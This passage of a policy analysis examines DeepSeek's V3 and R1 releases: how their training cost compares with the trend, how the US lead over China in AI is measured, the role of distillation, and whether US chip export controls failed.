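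Even if SemiAnalysis was right, the $1.6 billion covered chips that DeepSeek shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used them for trading, and that remained available for other work after V3 was finished. It was therefore not the cost of V3. A company can own a billion dollars' worth of chips and use $5.6 million worth of their time on one run, so some critics were wrong to take the larger figure as proof that the smaller one was a lie.

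### Whether the claim was feasible

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025) calculated that DeepSeek's methods could produce the reported efficiency on H800s. It found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls, but it could not confirm that the company had used the 2,048 H800s it described.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because working out which chips trained a finished model is very hard. A proper test would mean buying H800s, rebuilding DeepSeek's low-level software and trying to reproduce a claimed 45-fold speed-up. The analysts thought it more practical to look at indirect signs such as electricity use, materials and staffing.

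A simpler check supports their view that the claim was feasible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H100's rated speed in sixteen-bit arithmetic. So DeepSeek's account doesn't require hidden chips, though it depends on the number of tokens, which, as Amodei notes, outsiders cannot verify.

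The analysts also thought DeepSeek had probably distilled a strong American model, because the method is widely available and would have spared it expensive human feedback. They inferred this from incentives and had no direct evidence of copying. If they are right, another company paid part of the cost of DeepSeek's models.

### Against the trend

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the most expensive training runs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, because companies keep building larger models. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. This falling trend is the fairer comparison for V3, which was not the most capable model of its day.

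Amodei guessed that this cost falls by a factor of about four a year. By the end of 2024, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost as little as a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of two, so one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal, and he called V3 "on-trend at best". By his numbers, V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

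Both of his factors are debatable. An older estimate by his team put the yearly improvement at a factor of only 1.68, though it covered algorithms alone. The factor of two is his opinion of a competitor's product. Here is what V3 should have cost under different assumptions, if Sonnet cost $30 million and a year separates the two models.

| Yearly fall in cost | If V3 equals Sonnet | If V3 is worse by a factor of two |
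|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 1.68 times | $17.9 million | $8.9 million |

The reported $5.6 million is about one and a half times the lowest of these figures and a third of the highest. V3's cost was probably somewhere between slightly above the trend and a third of it. Heim and Huang likewise call the cost "not unprecedented". Heim, Huang and Amodei all favour chip controls, and Amodei also sells a rival model, so they had reasons to play DeepSeek down. But V3 would count as a break with the past only if the trend were much slower or Sonnet had cost much more to train.

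### One run against whole budgets

Amodei was answering the claim that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". Even if the American figure is only one billion dollars, it is about 180 times DeepSeek's. The training runs for V3 and Sonnet differ in cost by a factor of about five, so the remaining factor of 36 comes from comparing one training run with a company's whole budget. Amodei also compared whole companies. He valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American developers had two or three times as many.

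By 28 January, Bank of America had already called the training figure "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But people continued to misread such figures after the panic. In its coverage of the *Nature* paper, ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared R1's $294,000 with a forecast that training a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

The training figure was probably not the whole reason for the alarm. R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than o1, whatever V3 had cost to train. But a low price alone had not caused a panic before. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. It beat R1 on the three benchmarks that Google published but got none of the attention. The obvious difference is that R1 was Chinese. Amodei thought V3's cost was ordinary, but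 he agreed that no Chinese company had ever before been the first to show the next expected fall in costs.

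## The American lead: what people believed and what was measured

V3's cost was closer to the existing trend than the headlines suggested. But the third premise is about belief, and people can change their minds for bad reasons. It still matters whether they were right, because officials who drop a safeguard may be responding to a real decline in the American lead or misjudging it, in which case better measurement could have saved the safeguard.

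### Four things called a lead

Most people who talk about the lead mean the gap between the best released American and Chinese models. R1 was direct evidence about that gap because it came close to o1.

Companies also have models that the public can't use yet. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but didn't release it until April 2025. In an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests, o3 scored 146.8 and R1 139.3, a difference of about six months' progress at the recent American pace. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the announcement and the release, but people who compared R1 with o1 in January were probably still measuring it against a model that OpenAI had already surpassed internally. R1's release didn't show how capable either side's unreleased models were.

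A lead can also mean more compute. R1 changed what people thought a given number of chips could achieve, but not how many chips either country had. By late 2026 the United States had roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk. Amodei's much smaller ratio of two or three compared DeepSeek with single American companies. He expected export controls to increase that ratio greatly with the next generation of chips.

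Adoption is a separate measure, and R1 plainly affected it. The DeepSeek app topped download charts in dozens of countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Who leads depends partly on whether one counts use or revenue. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese in August 2026. But providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

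### What people said before and after

*Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) gives the clearest account of how beliefs changed. In it, Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on global conflict, said on 12 February that the Americans had thought they were two years ahead of China, but that the lead now seemed "more like three-to-six months". He added that the two countries might even be level in algorithms.

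*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, by an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described a similar change. Until recently, according to the article, the conventional wisdom had been that the United States had a decisive advantage, partly because its companies could afford huge amounts of compute. The article called the gap "narrower than previously assumed", but denied that R1 was a true Sputnik moment, since DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. It is useful evidence for the premise because it connects belief in the American lead to the belief that chips were scarce.

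Both statements were made after the surprise, when people might exaggerate how confident everyone had been. Specialists, at least, were less complacent. On 8 December 2024, six weeks before R1, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) reported that experts considered leading Chinese models on a par with American ones, and that some thought China could overtake. It said this would probably leave policymakers "flummoxed". OpenAI's Chris Lehane was talking about Sputnik before R1 came out, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 in December.

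Later statements put the lead at well under two years, but they differ in tone. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counted. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, as saying that China was "nanoseconds behind". CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the reaction to DeepSeek's release of V4 in 2026 was muted. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared that July, though Sacks had treated a similar figure as a reason to hurry.

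None of these statements measures a change in belief, which would require asking similar people the same question before and after the shock, say in December 2024 and February 2025. Download charts show that the public had heard of DeepSeek, but not what they thought about the American lead. Forecasts made on a single date cannot show a change either. Nvidia's share price can be compared before and after the shock, but it mostly reflects expected chip sales. The evidence therefore supports a fall in confidence among officials, executives and investors, but does not establish how large it was.

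### How to count a lag in months

Epoch AI measures the lead using model scores on its Capabilities Index. In effect, it takes the best Chinese model available on a given day, finds the most recent leading American model that scored no higher, and counts the months since that American model came out. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4.

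R1 scored 139.3. The nearest American scores in Epoch AI's list of frontier models are 136.6 for o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, and 142.7 for o1, released on 17 December. R1 beat o1-mini but fell more than a point short of o1, so its lag is counted from o1-mini's release and comes to just over four months. That is at the low end of Epoch's range for 2023 to 2025, which runs from four to 14 months and averages seven.

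A second calculation gives the same answer of about four months. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1's shortfall of 3.3 points against o1 represents about three months of progress, and R1 came out a month after o1.

But a small change in the scores could change the estimated lag a lot. If R1 had equalled o1, as DeepSeek's own tests suggested, the lag would have been one month. Epoch's margins of error for the two models just overlap, so they may have been equal.

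The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrives, then drops suddenly. In April 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 only equalled R1, so by late May the lag had grown to about eight and a half months. On 28 May DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored 141.8, within a point of o1. Epoch's rule counts scores that close as equal, so the lag fell overnight to a little over five months. Without the one-point allowance, it would have stayed at eight and a half months.

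Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older", counting from training dates rather than release dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in late December, so the lag by release dates was six months. A critic writing in Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* objected that the Sonnet Amodei called better at coding was a newer version with the same name. Anthropic released that version in October. If the critic is right, Amodei had less evidence than he implied that V3 trailed the June model.

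### Why the choice of tests matters

DeepSeek V4's measured lag behind American models depended on who chose the benchmarks. CAISI (2026) found that V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had published, but performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the benchmarks CAISI selected.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty both have to be inferred from the answers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

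P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the ability and difficulty values that best fit the observed results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI then draws a trend line through the best models from each country and measures the gap between the lines in months.

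The results for V4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, show why the selection matters so much.

| Test | Opus 4.6, % | DeepSeek V4, % |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 91 | 90 |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46 | 32 |

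V4 kept up in mathematics and science but fell behind in the other three areas. PortBench is not public, and CAISI used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, so a developer would have had trouble training for either. CAISI is an American government body and might like to find an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind.

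Easy tests also hide a gap because leading models that get nearly everything right have little room to differ. Today Headline's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reports Stanford's finding that the American advantage on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from nearly 20 percentage points in 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Anyone who relied on that test would have thought the lead was gone before R1 existed. A percentage gap doesn't translate into months either. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026, but 6% could represent a few weeks of progress on one test and a year on another.

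Some estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing China with the United States. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index for this. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, instead looked at the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The late-2026 figure from 80,000 Hours draws on dozens of tests.

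| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | V3 with earlier American models, by training date | 7–10 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese with best American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | Chinese with American trend, spring 2026 | 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open with closed models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Open with closed models, by length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
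| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese with best American models, late 2026 | 6.5 |

These numbers are too different in method to form a trend. They do agree that China was months behind, neither level nor years behind.

### What distillation contributes

China's lag of six and a half months is surprisingly short for a country with a sixteenth of the compute. According to 80,000 Hours, which attributes the difference to distillation, researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone.

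To distil another company's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers and any visible reasoning. This saves the most on abilities that the original developer had to find by trial and error. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem in training, many of them failures, whereas someone who copies a finished model can pay for one good answer. American companies now use over half their compute on such trial-and-error methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. DeepSeek was distilling its own model in that case, but the technique also works on other companies' models.

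Chinese researchers were distilling OpenAI's models before R1. The Business Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cites a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. The article also notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

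The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, likewise told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The institute's estimate fits the other figures if each fourfold advantage in compute is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is two such steps, worth 13 months together, and distillation removes one step, leaving a gap of six and a half months. This fit doesn't confirm the estimate, because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to copy.

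ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* arrives at a similar total, with China 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. But it attributes the difference to "drafting", a cycling term for riding in someone else's slipstream. Besides distillation, this includes using efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, buying the same training material more cheaply, reading research and stealing secrets. It attributes less than half of the difference to distillation itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to take this broader explanation seriously. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute, which suggests that knowing something can be done helps others do it.

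American companies have made increasingly large accusations. Fudan University (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September, according to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic's count was more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China, in a letter that Toner (2026) cites in Senate testimony.

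Several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people close to Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers had made genuine innovations.

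ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported motive was to avoid trouble with the White House. Another, which AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* attributes to Chinese media, was that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever let a company get ahead. The ban is fairly good evidence that copying was common, since a ban would otherwise have been pointless.

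If followers depend on the leader this much, a delay shrinks the lead less than the idea of an AI race implies. ChinaTalk gives the example of an American decision to hold back new models for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's countermeasures, which the company says have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months. But new chip curbs arrived at almost the same time, in November 2026, so it will be hard to separate their effects from those of the countermeasures.

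All of this explains the situation in 2026 better than it explains R1. Anthropic's counts cover recent use of Claude. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because o1 showed users only its final answers. DeepSeek might still have trained V3 on answers from American models, as the University of Virginia analysts suspected.

### How far the lead moved in January 2025

The day before R1 came out, DeepSeek's best model was V3. If V3 roughly matched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, China was then about seven months behind by release dates. R1 cut the gap to about four months, or perhaps to one if it equalled o1. So the American lead in released models shrank, probably by about three months, and then grew to eight and a half months by late May. The American advantage in compute did not change.

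According to Goodrich, people's estimate of the American lead fell from two years to between three and six months. That drop of at least 18 months is several times the measured change. But the old estimate was much too high, since the largest gap Epoch found from 2023 to 2025 was 14 months. For people who had believed in a two-year lead, R1 mostly corrected an error they could have discovered earlier, and three to six months was a reasonable estimate for January 2025. People who concluded that China had caught up underestimated the lead.

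The third premise is therefore probably true of the officials and executives who had been confident, but less so of specialists. R1 mostly changed what they believed about the lead, while the lead itself stayed within its usual range. Any safeguard that needed a two-year lead was already doubtful before DeepSeek's January releases.

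## Whether the episode showed that chip export controls had failed

Export controls were the first of the four safeguards that people questioned, because DeepSeek had built R1 on American-designed chips more than two years after Washington began restricting their sale to China. On 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Amodei argued the same day that R1 made the controls more important. Who was right depends partly on what the controls were meant to do.

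### The rules and the gap in them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence for export. It scores a chip's speed as follows:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip below either limit could be exported without a licence.

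Nvidia soon found a way below the second limit, as Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its chips contain fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. By blowing fuses on the A100, then its best chip, Nvidia slowed the connections but left the processing power intact, and it sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. Officials had assumed that a special chip for China would take years to develop and that Chinese buyers would have to make do with the 2017 V100. Former officials told Allen that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it didn't change the rule until October 2023.

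The new rule dropped the connection-speed test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS looked instead at performance density, a chip's score divided by its area. That ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which computes slowly enough to pass but has fast memory.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed, gigabytes a second | Legal in China without a licence |
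|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Until April 2025 |

### What the controls were for

The US government has given more than one purpose for the chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the 2022 and 2023 controls restricted China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the aim was broader. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. Supporters outside government add a third aim, to keep a large American advantage in compute whatever Chinese engineers achieve with the chips they have.

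| Aim | What would show failure |
|---|---|
| Deny military use | The Chinese armed forces get the computing they need |
| Slow Chinese AI | Chinese AI is as advanced as it would have been without controls |
| Preserve a compute advantage | Chinese companies close the gap in total compute |

R1 provides little evidence about the first aim. Heim and Huang point out that a use such as mass surveillance needs many chips, while an application with a single user needs few. Controls can therefore hinder large-scale uses but have little effect on small ones, which a cheap, capable model makes even easier.

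R1 seems to bear most directly on the second aim, because a Chinese model had come within months of the best American one. But testing that aim means comparing China's progress with what it would have been without controls, which nobody observed. As for the third aim, R1 did not change how many chips either country had.

A smaller American lead is, if anything, a reason to tighten the controls. Support for them is more likely to fall if people stop believing that chips largely determine who can build the best AI. DeepSeek's figure of six million dollars for training costs therefore threatened this safeguard more than R1's test scores did.

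### The argument that the controls backfired

In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), Villasenor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American companies and officials assumed that advanced AI requires enormous amounts of compute.
2. The controls made compute scarce for Chinese developers.
3. Scarcity pushed those developers to find efficient methods that Americans, with plenty of chips, had less reason to look for.
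4. China will eventually make its own leading chips, and will then have both the chips and the methods.

He said his conclusion depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. He also noted two older weaknesses in the controls: restricted chips were sold on a black market, and Chinese companies could use chips located abroad. He advised outpacing China through domestic investment and light regulation of AI.

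Nvidia made a commercial version of the argument. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%, with local competitors taking the rest. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to build their software around Huawei's chips, so Nvidia loses revenue and the developers stop depending on its products. The argument could still be right even though Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.

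### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

Heim and Huang answer the first premise by separating two effects of a more efficient method. Small developers can reach an existing level of ability, which they call the access effect, and large developers can build something better, which they call the performance effect. If a method doubles efficiency, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 4,000, and one with 200,000 can do what used to take 400,000, so the larger company keeps its hundredfold advantage. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

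American companies also seem to have responded by buying more chips. Allen reports that after R1 the four largest buyers, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, announced plans to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, and that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose as customers tried DeepSeek's models. The field's history made this predictable. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years. That makes 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction, yet demand for chips grew enormously over the same period.

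The reply works well if the aim is to stay ahead, but less well for abilities that are dangerous above some fixed level, because the access effect matters there even if the leader moves further ahead. Heim and Huang largely accept this. They write that AI capabilities will inevitably spread, that controls delay the spread, and that governments should use the delay to build defences against harmful uses.

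### How scarce DeepSeek's chips were

The second premise is the weakest, because DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the 12 months to that date, though this includes chips that few people use for AI. Allen cites reporting that the A800 and H800 were so close to the A100 and H100 that there was little demand for large-scale smuggling. DeepSeek's parent company also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls.

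V3 finished training only about a year after the H800 ban, using chips that predated the ban. Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. They expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres, particularly if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips each. They also expected the controls to affect a whole industry more than any single training run, since AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve customers.

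Lin and Heim add that if the government had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which compute 6.7 times slower than the H100. V3 took 57 days to train on 2,048 H800s. Based on raw speed alone, it would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s. DeepSeek could still have finished in 57 days with about 13,700 H20s, fewer than half of the 30,000 that SemiAnalysis thought it had. An earlier rule would therefore probably have delayed V3 or made it more expensive, but not prevented it.

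The defenders of the controls also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. This can be reconciled with their claim that the controls had not yet taken effect, because Liang could have had enough chips for V3 and still been unable to buy as many as he wanted for later work. A second remark by Liang is weaker evidence than they suggest. Allen says the H800 caused the two-to-fourfold compute penalty that Liang described. But in the passage that Heim and Huang quote, Liang mentions a twofold gap in results for the same computing power and another twofold gap in data efficiency, without referring to the type of chip.

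After the app became popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely. If he is right, by early 2025 the controls had begun to limit how many people DeepSeek could serve, even though they had not stopped it from training R1.

### Whether scarcity produced the innovation

Villasenor's third premise is partly true, since some of DeepSeek's methods made up for the H800's slow connections. But Allen notes that DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, because high-frequency traders make money by being nanoseconds faster than their competitors. American AI companies were also pursuing efficiency.

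Lin and Heim argue that if having less compute really led to better innovation, small startups would be leading the field. This refutes only an extreme version of the claim. Scarcity might encourage efficient methods and still hurt a company overall, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Critics also tend to leave out Allen's point that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so chips that didn't go to China mostly went to American customers. The controls would therefore have helped American developers even if they hadn't slowed Chinese ones.

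The evidence available in early 2025 favored the defenders of the controls. But defenders can always say that a policy needs more time, and by late 2026 the October 2023 rule was three years old. China was then about six and a half months behind, close to its average lag from 2023 to 2025. Either the controls had slowed China less than their supporters expected, or Chinese companies had found ways to compensate, for instance by training on the answers of American models.

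### What happened after the controls of 2007

The fourth premise is about whether a country that loses access to a product learns to make it. The best evidence comes from an earlier set of controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a June 2007 rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. A 2006 draft listed 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, BIS removed 18 and restricted the other 59.

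The removed products made a natural comparison group. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any restricted product before 2007 with firms that had imported only the ones BIS dropped:

effect = change among firms that lost access − change among comparison firms

If patent applications rose by 50% in the first group and 10% in the second, this comparison would attribute 40 percentage points of the first group's increase to the controls. The actual calculation also accounted for lasting differences between firms, yearly changes in each county, and whether firms were already growing or patenting quickly.

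| Outcome for firms that lost access | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to restricted products | +65.1% |
| Patent applications on other subjects | +41.6% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

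The controls cut off supplies, and firms couldn't fully replace them from other countries. The firms then invented more, in many fields. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their related patent applications by 361%, though from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies that they had been filing about one a year for every 50 firms.

When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, the patent effects remained but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method required complete data for every firm, so its sample was much smaller. It gave similar estimates, but many were no longer significant. The number of patents granted also rose, which suggests that firms were not simply applying for patents on copied technology.

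The supplier result may be exaggerated. The records of who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same relationships existed before 2007. But a firm that invented a substitute after the controls would have been more likely to show up as a supplier in 2014. Another problem is that BIS considered military value first when it chose the 18 dropped products, and the Chinese government may have been subsidising research in the militarily valuable fields anyway.

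Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School, who worked on the study, has applied it to DeepSeek. "It turned out, China didn't need the most advanced chips," she told Forbes India. But DeepSeek is a poor example of her finding, because the firms in her study lost nearly all of their American supply, whereas DeepSeek had been able to buy H800s. Huawei and its suppliers fit the finding much better. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

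The result probably does not apply in full even to Huawei. The 2007 list ran from jet engines to hydraulic fluids and ball bearings, many of which a competent manufacturer can learn to make. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it cannot sell them to China. ASML's chief executive has said that this will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Wen herself says that controls can still work for things a country finds hard to make or do without. Patents also measure effort better than success, and Lin and Heim report that Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Economists who have studied more recent American sanctions on China disagree about whether the targeted firms patent more or less.

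But Huawei has made some progress since. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target of 2027. If that works, it will support Villasenor's fourth premise far better than R1 did.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Once H800 sales became illegal, smuggling grew. By early 2024, according to Allen's industry sources, smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale. He cites journalists who interviewed members of eight networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in Chinese transactions. Before an inspection, some smugglers relabeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China.

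Amodei thought that smuggling on this scale didn't defeat the purpose of the controls, even if they had failed to stop DeepSeek. He argued that a country can hide a billion dollars of trade, roughly the value of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, but would struggle to hide ten billion. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. At $20,000 each, even one million would cost $20 billion.

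Chinese companies could also rent chips outside China, which was easier than smuggling them in. The practice was well known before R1. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

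The law on renting computing power was unclear. In 2023 BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

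According to Singh, the Institute for Progress estimated that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Losing that quarter might set China back by only about six weeks on average, if a fourfold difference in compute is worth about six and a half months, as the institute's other estimates imply. The delay would be far longer for a company that trains mainly on rented chips.

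### From the diffusion rule to the H200

A week before R1's release, the Biden administration had tried to close the rental gap with its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with lighter treatment for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Three days after announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told chip factories to check their customers more carefully in a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Lin and Heim connect this second rule to the discovery that TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei.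 Both rules came before R1, so the controls were already getting stricter when the shock arrived.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with the countries that the rule ranked below the closest allies. It did not cite DeepSeek as a reason. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and foreign partners. The administration kept the direct restrictions on China and warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American law.

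The policy that DeepSeek most likely influenced is the one on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which at first became stricter. Amodei, Heim and Huang, and Lin and Heim all cited DeepSeek in arguing that the United States should stop these sales. So did the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, within days of the sell-off. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement. It told Nvidia it was doing so because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention DeepSeek.

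Three months later the administration let Nvidia resume selling the chip, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and officials also linked the decision to trade talks over rare earths. Lutnick's reasoning is much closer to Huang's argument than to a conclusion drawn from R1. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

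Trade talks led BIS to loosen another rule that autumn. In September it had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that the bureau suspended the change in November, after negotiations with China.

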